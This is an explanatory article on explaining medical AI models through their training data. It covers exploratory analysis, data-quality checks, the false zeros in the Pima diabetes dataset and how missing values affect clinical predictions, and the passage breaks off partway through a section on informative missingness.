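# Explaining medical AI through its training data: exploratory analysis, dataset documentation and dataset summaries

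## What does it mean to explain a medical AI through its training data?

A medical AI model estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of a complication, using patterns that a learning algorithm extracted from the records of earlier patients. Explaining the model's behaviour therefore requires describing those records, including who the patients were, what the staff measured, what they left out and how they recorded the outcome. Data-level explainability refers to methods that provide this description. It differs from methods for understanding the model's internal workings and from post-hoc explanation, which gives reasons for a particular output after training, for example by ranking the inputs that mattered most.

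### A sepsis model, piece by piece

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Suppose a hospital wants a model that warns staff some hours before sepsis sets in. The developers start from electronic health records, the digital files that staff keep for treatment and billing. One record in their dataset might cover one hospital stay. Its features are the model's inputs, such as age, temperature, heart rate, white-cell count, blood lactate level and perhaps the hour of each blood test. Its label is the answer the model learns to predict, here whether the patient developed sepsis. Somebody has to decide whether a "yes" is defined by, for example, a billing code or a rule about laboratory values, which could not be expected to pick out exactly the same patients.

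The training set is the group of records the algorithm uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until the predicted risks fit the labels. The developers hold back other records, the test set, to measure how well the model works on patients who were not in the training set. If both sets come from the same hospital and the same years, a good test score is evidence that the model works on similar patients, but little evidence that it works at another hospital, even a nearby one.

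Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC. For a model that predicts sepsis, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients who developed sepsis had predicted risks of 80% and 30%, and three who did not had 50%, 20% and 10%. Of the six possible pairs, the model ranks all correctly except the 30% and 50% pair, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

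Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of patients given a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should develop sepsis. In the example, the five risks add up to 1.9 expected cases and two patients fell ill, so the predictions are close on average. If every prediction were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the number of expected cases would fall to 0.95. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed threshold would then miss patients because of an error that the AUROC does not measure.

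Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, add a requirement that neither measure covers: a patient's predicted risk should stay roughly the same when developers retrain the model. They also cite evidence that AI is in use at many healthcare organisations, for example to catch sepsis early, but that just 38% describe the results as highly successful. The known causes they list for this limited success include biased or mislabelled training data and differences between the patients in the training set and those on the ward, and someone could look for both problems in the records.

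### Where the data sit among the kinds of explanation

Much of this literature follows the division in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of 410 articles by Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023). They split the field into four axes: explaining the data, explaining the model, explaining its outputs after training (post-hoc), and assessing the quality of the explanations. They assign six questions to the data axis. The table puts these questions in plain words and applies them to the sepsis dataset.

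| Question | In the sepsis dataset | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of information is there? | Vital signs, laboratory values, times, diagnosis codes | Reading the data |
| What can one infer from it? | Whether high lactate goes with sepsis | The data and some medicine |
| Which portions matter most? | Perhaps the hours before the first antibiotic | A decision about what they matter for |
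| How is the information distributed? | Ages, spread of lactate values, share of stays with sepsis | Counts and plots |
| Would fewer dimensions improve performance? | Whether to drop 40 of 60 laboratory tests | Training and testing a model |
| Would a summary explain better? | Whether ten typical stays convey the whole | Trying it on people |

The questions on the list differ in kind, since the one about dimensions concerns model performance and can't be answered by inspecting records. Ali and colleagues illustrate their scheme with census data and a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, so they don't address the peculiarities of clinical records.

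Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023) give a medical version in *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*. They selected 74 publications from 2,241 search results and divided the field into three levels: before modelling, during the choice of a model, and after. Their questions for the first level overlap with the six above, but two are new and clinical: why the developers collected these features for these patients, and "Is clinical data clean and balanced?" In the sepsis example, a truthful answer to the second would take pages, because most patients never develop sepsis, staff order lactate tests for only some patients, and what counts as "clean" depends on what the model is for.

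Two of the examples that Nasarian and colleagues give for this level involve changing the data rather than describing it. Their example of standardising a dataset's description is a heart-imaging study whose developers removed noise, resized the images and generated artificial ones. Their example of summarising is a study that cut a pulse signal into 30-second pieces and rescaled them. These steps may well improve a model, but they do not show what is in the dataset, and a description ought to report each of them.

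Both reviews count feature engineering (building more meaningful inputs from raw ones) and knowledge graphs (maps of medical concepts and the relations between them) as data explainability. The sections below cover only exploration, description and summary, which deal with the records as the developers found them.

Other authors divide the subject slightly differently. Pastor's course slides from the Politecnico di Torino, *Pre-modeling Explainability*, divide it into before, during and after modeling. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) classes training data and population coverage as "transparency" and reserves "explainability" for individual predictions. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) include data as one of six components. They note that most surveys concentrate on predictions,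 and they name only four earlier ones that address the data at all.

### What a model could have learned, and what it did learn

Data-level explanation is inherently limited because training records show what a model could have learned, not what it did learn. For example, if night-time blood tests are associated with sepsis in the training set, a model may use the hour of the test to predict sepsis, or it may rely only on lactate and temperature.

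D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data. They tested for this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, using the hospital records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They trained the model 15 times, using three variants of the network and five random seeds for each. The seed fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values of the model's internal numbers. On a 100-point measure that rewards catching cases without raising false alarms, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61.

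Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad routine panel. When staff worry about a patient, they order extra tests at other hours, often with a narrower panel. The recorded hour of a test and the other tests ordered with it are therefore clues to what the staff already suspect, and a model could use them. An analyst could find this pattern with a few plots before anyone trained a model.

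No plot could show how much each of the 15 models relied on the time of day. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by shifting the clock times in the test records, then also removing blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the models' results differed more from one another. Two models that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other. The researchers concede that neither cue is purely administrative, because kidney function varies over the day, so part of the drop may come from losing real physiological information. That loss cannot explain why two models with the same design and data reacted so differently.

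Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate the two questions more cleanly in *UNMASK*, a study from outside medicine. They worked with classifiers that label pairs of sentences as contradictory or not. In the training data, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. To test whether a model uses such a cue, they rewrote sentences to remove the cue but keep the meaning, and measured how much the prediction changed. Of ten cues that had passed their statistical checks on the dataset, the language model BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. On a separate task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, they found no cue that the models exploited. An audit of the data alone would therefore have identified every correlation correctly but been wrong, to varying degrees, about which ones the models used.

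How much this limit matters depends on the kind of model. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a risk. Its standard fitting method tends to reach a single solution for a given dataset, so the records and training procedure largely determine the model. Miller and Blume retrained both logistic regression models and neural networks 100 times on data that included deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Overall performance was often similar, but for the networks, changing only the random seed could shift a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set.

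Chance in training can affect a medical image model's predictions a little or a lot. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each network on each dataset, identical except for the starting values of the last layer. The copies of one network were unanimous on all but 1.2% of blood-cell images, while the copies of another were unanimous on only 50% of breast ultrasounds. On some images, every copy made the same error. Chance in training cannot explain those errors, and the shared training data are an obvious possible cause.

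In some datasets a cue is so informative that a well-trained model is almost certain to use it. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may be based on information missing from the photograph, so the best-scoring model on such data has to use it. An auditor who notices the ink can predict fairly confidently that the model relies on it, but can only suspect that a model relies on the timing of creatinine tests.

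### Why explaining the model is not enough

A post-hoc explanation of a model trained on bad data can be accurate, look sensible and still mislead. This is the risk of the natural approach, which is to explain the trained model directly without examining the records.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe two links between a disease and the explanation of a medical model. Researchers check the first link, from the disease to the model, by comparing predictions with outcomes. They check the second, from the model to the explanation, by testing whether the explanation correctly reports what the model computes. Neither check uses knowledge of how the disease works, so even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't show whether a feature is part of the illness or just happens to be useful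 for prediction in that dataset. Settling that question requires knowledge from another source.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* describes a pneumonia model that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of complications. The pattern was real in its training records, because hospitals treated patients with asthma aggressively. A faithful explanation of the model would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor would have caught this error because the link sounds absurd.

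Explanations are more worrying when they sound right. Suppose the sepsis model ranks lactate as its most important feature. A clinician will accept this because high lactate is a well-known warning sign. But if the developers filled in a normal value wherever nobody ordered the test, the lactate value may partly indicate that someone was worried enough to order it, and the ranking would look the same either way. Nasarian and colleagues identify the human part of the problem as confirmation bias, where people tend to assume that the model used the feature they themselves find important.

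Oh and Jin write about scientific claims, and they accept that a reliable model gives good grounds for believing its predictions. A hospital that wants only warnings might accept a model that relies on ordering habits, for as long as those habits last. Post-hoc methods can also help find faults in data. Nasarian and colleagues cite a skin-cancer case in which heat maps, which show the image regions that influenced the output, revealed that the model was using surgical markings. They recommend looking for patterns across many explanations rather than trusting a single one.

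This is a reason to both examine the training data and test the model. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) includes a checklist in which developers search the data for hidden links between labels and circumstances, such as when surgeons use an instrument only at a late stage of disease. Developers then alter those circumstances under controlled conditions to see whether the predictions change.

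### Who needs what

Developers can use data explanations most directly because they can still act on them. For the sepsis model, they need to know how often lactate is missing and in which patients, and whether any feature was entered after the diagnosis.

A doctor on a maternity ward has good reason to ask whether a model's training set included any pregnant women, and no explanation of a single prediction will answer that. Ali and colleagues and Nasarian and colleagues both say that clinicians mainly want to know why the model produced a particular result, which therefore seems too narrow. Paterakis and colleagues do include, among the questions decision-makers ask, whether the data sources can be trusted across all operating conditions. They also cite a small user study in which experts examining diagnostic explanations asked for access to the raw data.

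Regulators and auditors assess a product as a whole rather than its individual predictions. According to *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025), regulatory frameworks increasingly require institutions to justify how they select and use training data. For the sepsis model, that means documenting which hospitals and years the records came from, which patients are missing and how the developers defined a case of sepsis, in enough detail for an outsider to check.

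## What does an exploratory analysis of clinical data look for?

Exploratory data analysis (EDA) means examining a dataset with counts, summary statistics and plots before building a model on it. Ali and colleagues describe its result as a list of the dataset's main characteristics, such as the number of variables, their means and ranges, and the missing values. Software can produce that list in seconds, but with clinical data it takes longer to work out whether each number means what it appears to mean.

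MIDAS's *Exploratory Data Analysis with AI*, a chapter of a guide for researchers, recommends going through the data twice. The analyst first checks whether the data are trustworthy and lists the faults. After cleaning the data, the analyst studies how the variables relate to one another and to the outcome. Cleaning comes first because a correlation in uncleaned records may result from how the data were recorded rather than from anything about the patients.

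This work may help more than a more elaborate model would. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, argue that better data are more likely than complex methods to improve predictions from clinical tables. They cite a 2019 review of 145 comparisons in which machine learning ranked patients no better than standard logistic regression. The review supports their point about complex methods, but it did not measure how much cleaner records would have improved predictions.

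### From a single row to the relations between variables

The analyst first checks what each row of the table represents. In the sepsis dataset, each row was a hospital stay, but other hospital tables have one row per blood test, day or diagnosis code. In a table of blood tests, a patient who spent three weeks in intensive care might have 100 rows and a patient who went home the next day only two, so an average over rows mostly describes the very ill. The analyst has to condense the table so that each row is one case for which the model will make a prediction.

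The next checks are for wrong data types, inconsistent units and impossible values. A column of numbers that the software reads as text often contains entries such as "<0.5" or "see note". Two peaks in the glucose values may mean that one laboratory reports in mg/dL and another in mmol/L. These units differ by a factor of about 18, and the fix is to convert one into the other. A body temperature of 370 is probably 37.0 with the decimal point missing.

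Extreme values need different handling from impossible ones. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, objects to routinely removing outliers, because each one belongs to a patient and may have a clinical cause. In the sepsis data, a lactate level of 15 mmol/L is rare but real, and it comes from the kind of patient the hospital wants the model to find. It makes sense to correct impossible values or mark them as missing, and to look up extreme ones in the patient's record.

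Counting the missing values in each column is quick, but counting them by subgroup is usually more informative. MIDAS gives the example of a study with 8,000 rows and 42 columns from several sites, in which about 12% of the rows lack one critical variable. Most of the gaps come from a single site, so it is better to ask the staff there what happened before filling in some 960 values with estimates, because how to handle missing values depends largely on why they are missing.

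Comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct patients shows whether any patients appear more than once. If 10,000 stays belong to 7,000 patients, the developers should keep each patient's stays together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise they would partly be testing the model on patients whose other records it was trained on.

The analyst then splits the important variables by hospital, year, sex, age and ethnicity. This shows which patients are scarce or absent, which may lead the developers to collect more data or to restrict the intended use. It also shows changes in recording. Schuemie, Huser and Blacketer, in *Data Quality*, a handbook chapter, give three examples from plots over time:

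- In one database the bulk of the records began in 2005, but a few dated from around 1961, almost certainly by mistake.
- In another plot, a diabetes diagnosis suddenly became more common when the country changed its reimbursement rules. The true number of people with diabetes had probably not changed.
- Depression diagnoses rose gradually and then dropped sharply. The drop coincided with a switch to a new edition of the diagnosis codes, and it arose because the table that translated the codes left one out.

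The analyst can delete the 1961 records and repair the translation table, but nobody can recover the diabetes diagnoses that doctors would have made if the rules had stayed the same. The developers might train only on the years after the change, which would leave them with a smaller dataset.

The frequency of the outcome gives a baseline for judging the model. If 4% of stays involve sepsis, a model that never gives a warning is right for 96% of stays. Schuemie and colleagues recommend comparing the frequency with outside knowledge and with other databases. If a condition is common in one database and absent from another, the data may be faulty, the case definition may be wrong, or the hospitals may treat different patients.

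Finally, an exploratory analysis looks at how variables relate to each other. A variable that predicts the outcome almost perfectly is suspect, since staff may have entered it after the diagnosis. Two correlated variables may be duplicates, but Salih warns against dropping one automatically. Glucose and insulin, for example, rise together in people without diabetes but mean different things to a doctor. Ali and colleagues plotted every feature in their census data side by side, saw that capital gains did not separate high earners from low earners, and suggested that developers could leave that feature out. This is risky, because a feature that separates nothing by itself may still be useful in combination with others.

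### The zeros in the Pima diabetes data

The *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (1990), a small, widely used dataset from the National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, shows how much can depend on one of these steps. It covers 768 women of Pima heritage, aged 21 or over, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. Each row contains eight features for one woman and a label for diabetes, which is positive for 268 women (34.9%). The institute selected these records from a larger database under several constraints, so this percentage does not estimate how common diabetes was in the community.

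The definition of the label also needs checking. The institute's description counts a woman as diabetic if her blood glucose two hours after a test drink was at least 200 mg/dL at any survey examination, or if routine care had revealed the disease. *Medical-informed machine learning* describes the same label as a diagnosis within five years. One of the eight features is also a two-hour glucose value. A developer who wants to predict future diabetes therefore needs to confirm that the feature comes from an earlier examination than the label, but the institute's description gives no dates for either.

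The description also lists the missing values as "None", but in five of the columns a zero means that nobody made or recorded the measurement. The first three women in the file all have an insulin level of 0, and the third also has a skin thickness of 0. A living person cannot have a blood pressure or a body mass index (BMI) of 0.

*Medical-informed machine learning* reports the share of missing values in each of these columns, which gives the number of women without a measurement. The institute's published means count these missing values as zeros. For insulin, multiplying the published mean of 79.8 by all 768 women gives a total of about 61,286. Dividing this total by the 394 women with a real measurement gives a mean of about 155.5, nearly twice the published figure.

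| Column | Zeros | Share of women | Mean with zeros | Mean without zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (µU/mL) | 374 | 48.7% | 79.8 | 155.5 |
| Skin thickness (mm) | 227 | 29.6% | 20.5 | 29.1 |
| Blood pressure (mm Hg) | 35 | 4.6% | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 11 | 1.4% | 32.0 | 32.5 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 5 | 0.7% | 120.9 | 121.7 |

(The institute rounded its means, so the final digit in the last column may be off by one.)

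The median represents the real measurements even less well than the mean here, although analysts often prefer it because extreme values barely affect it. Because 374 of the 768 values are zeros, the median falls between the tenth and eleventh smallest real measurements. The standard deviation is more informative. At 115.2 it is larger than the mean, which in a quantity that can't be negative suggests either a long tail of high values or many zeros. A histogram would show immediately which it is.

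People who noticed the zeros handled them differently. mlbench, a package for the statistics language R, includes a corrected copy of the *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* that marks them as missing. *Pima.tr*, from the R package MASS, drops the insulin column and excludes 236 women with incomplete records, leaving 532. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* replaces each zero with the median of the woman's outcome group, replaces outliers with medians too, and reports a mean insulin level of 141.8. The mean insulin level for the same 768 women can therefore be 79.8, 155.5 or 141.8, depending on how the data are cleaned. Filling gaps by outcome group also causes a worse problem, because it puts information about the outcome into the inputs, and a new patient's outcome group is unknown.

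Published counts of the zeros differ. *An enhanced diabetes prediction amidst COVID-19 using ensemble models* matches the table for glucose, blood pressure and BMI. *Accurate Diabetes Risk Stratification Using Machine Learning* gives 27 zeros for BMI instead of 11, and *A remote healthcare monitoring framework for diabetes prediction using machine learning* gives only 140 for insulin and 192 for skin thickness. Altered copies of the file or typing errors could explain the differences. The MASS documentation also appears to contain an error. It divides 532 women into a training set of 200 and a test set of "the remaining 322", but these add up to 522.

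Zeros that stand for missing values still cause confusion. *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection in Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025) notes the zeros but adds that they "are not NA placeholders". This is literally true, because the file contains zeros rather than NA, the usual code for a missing value. But a reader could easily conclude that the zeros are measurements.

Some zeros are real. Software can count zeros, but deciding what they mean requires knowing what the column measures. A woman may have had no pregnancies, and VIM's *Synthetic Pima Indians Diabetes Data* marks 0 as a valid value for that column. VIM, also an R package, now supplies 768 artificial rows in place of the real women's data. In the census data used by Ali and colleagues, Google's exploration tool Facets highlighted in red the high proportion of zeros for capital losses. Those zeros should probably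 be left alone, because most people have no capital losses in a given year.

### Automated checks for health records

An analyst can inspect nine columns by eye, but a hospital database may have hundreds. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn and colleagues, 2016) sets out a common scheme for checking them. Kahn and colleagues collected terms from publications, experts and the manuals of research networks, refined them over several rounds of feedback, and tested whether the scheme could accommodate ten existing terminologies. The scheme has three categories, which the table illustrates with examples from Schuemie and colleagues.

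| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Do values follow the required formats, links and calculations? | Does the recorded BMI match the one computed from height and weight? |
| Completeness | Are the expected variables and values present? | Does every person have a known gender? |
| Plausibility | Are the values believable, alone and over time? | Is the share of people with diabetes in line with the known figure? |

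The zeros in the Pima dataset show why the categories need to be separate. Each zero is a properly formatted number in a non-blank cell, so it passes simple conformance and completeness checks and fails only on plausibility.

Kahn and colleagues also distinguish verification, which relies on rules and knowledge available within the organisation, from validation, which compares the data with an outside reference. For example, a hospital verifies its data when it rejects a blood pressure of 0, and validates them when it compares its number of diabetes cases with a national survey. Validation can expose errors that seem plausible when the hospital checks only against its own rules and knowledge.

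The Data Quality Dashboard implements this scheme in software. It comes from OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an open collaboration whose members convert their databases to a shared format, the OMOP Common Data Model. Every converted database has the same tables and columns, so the developers can write a rule once as a template and the software fills in the details. One template counts the values in a column that fall below a given limit. It can find people supposedly born before 1850 or prescriptions with a drug supply of fewer than zero days. Twenty such templates produce more than 3,300 checks. Other checks look for events more than 60 days after a patient's death, prostate cancer in women, and measurements in the wrong units.

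For each check, the software calculates the percentage of records that break the rule and compares it with a threshold. *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them* (Blacketer, 2026) describes the threshold as the percentage of failed records that the user is willing to accept. Data can therefore pass a check and still contain errors. In an example from Schuemie and colleagues, 9% of the records in a drug table broke the rule, but the table passed because the threshold was 10%.

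Blacketer, Defalco and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Trust in Real-World Evidence Through Evaluation of Observational Data Quality*, tried the dashboard on insurance claims from Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Of 3,124 checks, 30 failed: 13 for conformance, 5 for completeness and 12 for plausibility. The 99% pass rate gives every check the same weight, although a single failure could concern the one column on which a model depends. The database also contained no laboratory results, so the test provides little evidence of how well the dashboard would work on the data used to train a sepsis model.

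Blacketer and colleagues describe how people usually handle data that fails a check. If a visit's end date is earlier than its start date, the usual fix is to use one of the two dates for both. A diagnosis dated before the patient's birth often comes from a medical history for which the patient gave no date, so the software inserted a default one. Nobody can recover the true date, so analysts typically delete the record. If clinicians have typed "WBC", "White Blood Cell" and "White BC" for the same test, the conversion may recognise none of them, and a standard analysis would then miss all the results unless someone matches the terms by hand.

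Plausible ranges for laboratory values have proved hard to set. The dashboard originally had limits for many measurements, which a team of physicians intended to exclude only biologically implausible values. According to OHDSI's release notes, version 2.0 removed most of these limits because users found that many of them flagged plausible values. The developers planned to restore the limits once they were more confident in them, but the notes up to version 2.8.9, from 2026, do not mention any general return of the limits. The dashboard also would not treat an insulin level of 0 as blank, so that value might well pass today. The team behind a sepsis model would have to write its own limits for lactate and white-cell counts.

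The dashboard is most useful where no single analyst can see all the data. *Temporal trends in epidemiology and patient characteristics of 36 cancers*, the protocol of an international study, covers twenty databases whose records stay with their owners. Each partner ran the dashboard locally, and the researchers then used a second tool to check whether the conversion had preserved the meaning of the cancer data. Schuemie and colleagues also recommend adding checks specific to the study, such as requiring that at least 90% of the records for a drug under study include the length of treatment.

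### Why the numbers need plots

Suppose one ward has lactate values of 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Both sets have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 (dividing by eight). The first ward's patients form two groups, with nobody at the average, so an analyst might ask whether the groups have different illnesses or whether two machines give different readings. In the second ward, six of the eight patients are at the average, and the analyst would investigate the 0. A plot shows the difference between the wards immediately, but a table of means and standard deviations hides it.

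Ali and colleagues make this point by citing Matejka, who built a set of scatterplots with Fitzmaurice to demonstrate it. They started with points in the shape of a dinosaur and repeatedly moved them slightly, while a program checked that the means, standard deviations and correlation stayed the same to two decimal places. This produced a star, a circle, sets of parallel lines and other shapes. Real records form clusters, curves and spikes that these statistics can't distinguish. For example, spikes at 120 and 130 in a histogram of blood pressures suggest that staff round their readings.

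### What projections show and distort

A clinical dataset may have 60 variables, far more than the two a scatterplot can show. Projection methods reduce them to two dimensions so that each patient can be plotted as a point. Analysts can then colour the points by hospital, year or outcome and look for groups. If the patients from one hospital cluster apart from the rest, that hospital may use different equipment or treat different kinds of patients.

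Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the variables that varies most across patients, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first two sums become the axes of the map. Ali and colleagues note that PCA is a good choice if the relations between variables are mostly linear. However, the result depends heavily on the units of the variables.

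In the Pima data, the first axis of an unscaled PCA map would consist almost entirely of insulin. Because its numbers are large, insulin has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of about 13,271, which is 88% of the total of about 15,141 for all eight features. Nearly half of the insulin variance comes from the gap between the false zeros and the real measurements. The 374 women without an insulin measurement would bunch together at one edge of the map, and a viewer could mistake them for a medical subgroup.

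Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep similar patients close together without assuming linear relations. t-SNE converts the distances between patients into probabilities of being neighbours, then arranges the points on a map so that neighbours there match those in the data as closely as possible. UMAP links each patient to the nearest others and draws the resulting network in two dimensions. Ali and colleagues suggest UMAP for large datasets, on which t-SNE is slow. Both methods mainly preserve close neighbours, so the size of a cluster and the distance between two clusters mean little. They can also split a continuous range of patients into separate clusters.

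The clusters on a t-SNE map also depend on how similarity is measured. Ali and colleagues mapped their census data with four distance measures. Three separated the clusters reasonably well, but the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the variables and the correlations between them, did not. An analyst who had tried only the Mahalanobis distance might have reported that there were no groups. A cluster on such a map is therefore a reason to check the original variables to see whether the patients in it really differ.

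### How exploration itself can mislead

Exploring the test set before designing a model can make the test results unreliable. The researchers who first used the Pima data trained their model on 576 women and tested it on the other 192. It correctly identified 76% of the women with diabetes and 76% of those without. If an analyst had first explored all 768 records and chosen the features that best separated the two groups, the test records would have influenced the model's design. The test results would then tend to be too favourable, by an amount that is hard to work out afterwards. The same problem could affect the published cutoff between "yes" and "no", a predicted value of 0.448. This cutoff makes the two percentages equal, and the institute's description does not specify which records the researchers used to choose it.

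As a precaution, analysts usually separate the test set first, explore only the training set, and apply the same cleaning rules to both. Some checks still have to include the test records, such as a search for patients who appear in both sets. Ali and colleagues also used Facets to compare the training and test sets of the census data, and found that the label values differed between them. Checks of format and identity do little harm, but the analyst should not examine the relation between the features and the outcome in the test set.

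Exploration also finds patterns that arise by chance. The 42 columns in the MIDAS example form 861 pairs. If none were related and the analyst tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about 43 would still look significant. Reporting only the most striking few makes them seem far more certain than they are. Checking a pattern in records that were not used to find it, ideally from another hospital, is a much better test.

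Many methods work better if every variable is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which would also stop insulin from dominating the PCA map. Salih objects that this removes the clinical units. A doctor can tell a patient how an extra kilogram affects the risk of heart disease, but "one standard deviation of weight" means little to either of them.

The objection seems too strong for simple rescaling, which developers can reverse if they keep the original mean and standard deviation. In the Pima data, for example, BMI has a standard deviation of 7.9, so a logistic regression that adds 0.79 to its risk score for each standard deviation adds 0.1 for each unit of BMI. Clinical meaning is harder to recover after PCA, because each component mixes kilograms, millimetres and years. Developers can trace the weights back to the original variables, but a single component may still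 have no clinical meaning.

Language models can now do much of the routine work. MIDAS recommends using them to write code, draw standard plots and flag anomalies, but recommends that the researcher decide whether it matters that 23% of a column's values are missing. This advice will probably still hold as models improve, because the importance of missing values often depends on facts that aren't in the file, such as why a clinic stopped ordering a test.

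In *PreXP*, Samuel and Sharaf (2025) tested a tool that profiles and cleans a dataset by fixed rules and uses a language model to explain each step. Ten participants took 33.4 minutes on average to prepare datasets of their own choice by hand, compared with 1.9 minutes for the tool. The effect on the resulting models was mixed. For stroke prediction, the tool raised the accuracy of one type of model from 69% to 83% and lowered that of another from 94% to 85%. Accuracy is a poor measure when few patients have a stroke. The paper's results table also lists the same six accuracies for stroke prediction and for recommending courses to students, so one set is probably a copying error.

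Samuel and Sharaf measured speed and accuracy, but not how many faults the tool found, missed or introduced. Measuring the error rate of a language model that explores clinical data on its own would require records with known faults, including some that look like ordinary measurements, as the Pima zeros do.

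## What do missing values do to a model?

The false zeros in the Pima data concealed missing values. Once an analyst has found such gaps, the developers must decide what to give the model in their place. Gaps are common even where staff monitor patients day and night. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, divided stays in a children's intensive care unit into four-hour windows and found no white-cell count in 77% of them.

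### Why values are missing

Statisticians usually sort missing values using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. It has three mechanisms, which differ in what the chance of a value being missing depends on. The clinical examples come from Digitale and colleagues.

- Missing completely at random: the chance is the same for every patient. A laboratory technician forgets to record a result, for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient.
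- Missing at random: the chance depends only on values that are in the record. A patient's height is missing, and the chance of that depends on weight and sex, which staff did record.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on something that is not in the record, such as the missing value itself. A doctor doesn't order a lactate test because the result would probably be normal.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because the missing values can follow a strict rule. If staff measured lactate in every patient with a fever and in nobody else, the other patients' lactate values would be missing at random, provided that the dataset includes everyone's temperature.

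Developers can often rule out the "completely at random" mechanism, for example when patients with a lactate result are older and have faster heart rates than patients without one. But the records can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random. Suppose 100 patients have a fever and staff measured lactate in 50 of them, with a mean of 2.5 mmol/L. If the other values are missing at random given the fever, those 50 patients would also average about 2.5. If doctors skipped the test in patients who looked well, they might average 1.3. The records fit both explanations equally well because the explanations differ only in the values that weren't measured.

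To settle whether the values are missing at random, someone would have to measure lactate in a sample of the untested patients, perhaps from leftover blood. Asking the doctors how they decide whom to test is cheaper and may be enough. Recording more of the signs that doctors respond to, such as confusion or mottled skin, makes "missing at random" more believable but doesn't prove it.

### What a model learns from a filled-in value

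Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. Doctors suspect sepsis in 200 of them and measure their lactate, which averages 3.0. Nobody measures lactate in the other 800, whose true mean is 1.2. The true mean for all patients is (200 × 3.0 + 800 × 1.2) / 1,000 = 1.56. Imputation fills in missing values with estimates, and the simplest version, mean imputation, uses the mean of the recorded values. Here it gives all 800 untested patients a lactate of 3.0. The column mean is then 3.0, nearly twice the true figure, and most of the healthy patients have a value that would worry a doctor.

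What a model learns from the lactate column depends on which patients develop sepsis. Suppose half of the tested patients have a lactate of 2.0 and half have 4.0, and that sepsis develops in 10% of patients in the table's first group, 50% in the second and 1% in the third. The last two columns of the table show the risks that a logistic regression would predict from lactate alone, and from lactate plus an extra column that marks whether the value was measured.

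| Patients | Lactate in the file | Developed sepsis | Predicted from lactate | Predicted with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tested | 2.0 | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 800 untested | 3.0 (filled in) | 1% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 100 tested | 4.0 | 50% | 40% | 50% |

Without the marker, the model has to fit one steadily rising curve to all three groups. It gives patients with a measured lactate of 2.0 a risk of 0.2%, although one in ten of them develops sepsis. The predicted risks still add up to 68 cases, the number that occurred, so a check of the average prediction would not reveal the fault. The AUROC is 0.78 without the marker and 0.90 with it.

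A decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes/no questions, could do well on these records without the marker. It could separate the patients at 3.0 from those at 2.0 and 4.0, and give the first group a risk of 1%. In effect, it would treat a lactate of 3.0 as a sign that nobody was worried. But it would also give a risk of 1% to a new patient whose measured lactate really is 3.0, while the logistic regression with the marker would give about 25%.

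### When the order is more informative than the result

Missingness is informative when the pattern of gaps carries information about patients. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the ordering and timing of tests carry. They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients who attended two large Boston hospitals within one year. The outcome was whether the patient was alive three years after that year ended.

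For each patient and kind of test, they picked one result at random. They started with a model based on age, sex and race, then added either the result (its value and any "high" or "low" flag) or the timing (the hour and the day of the week). If the patient had had the same test before, they also included the earlier test and the interval between the two.

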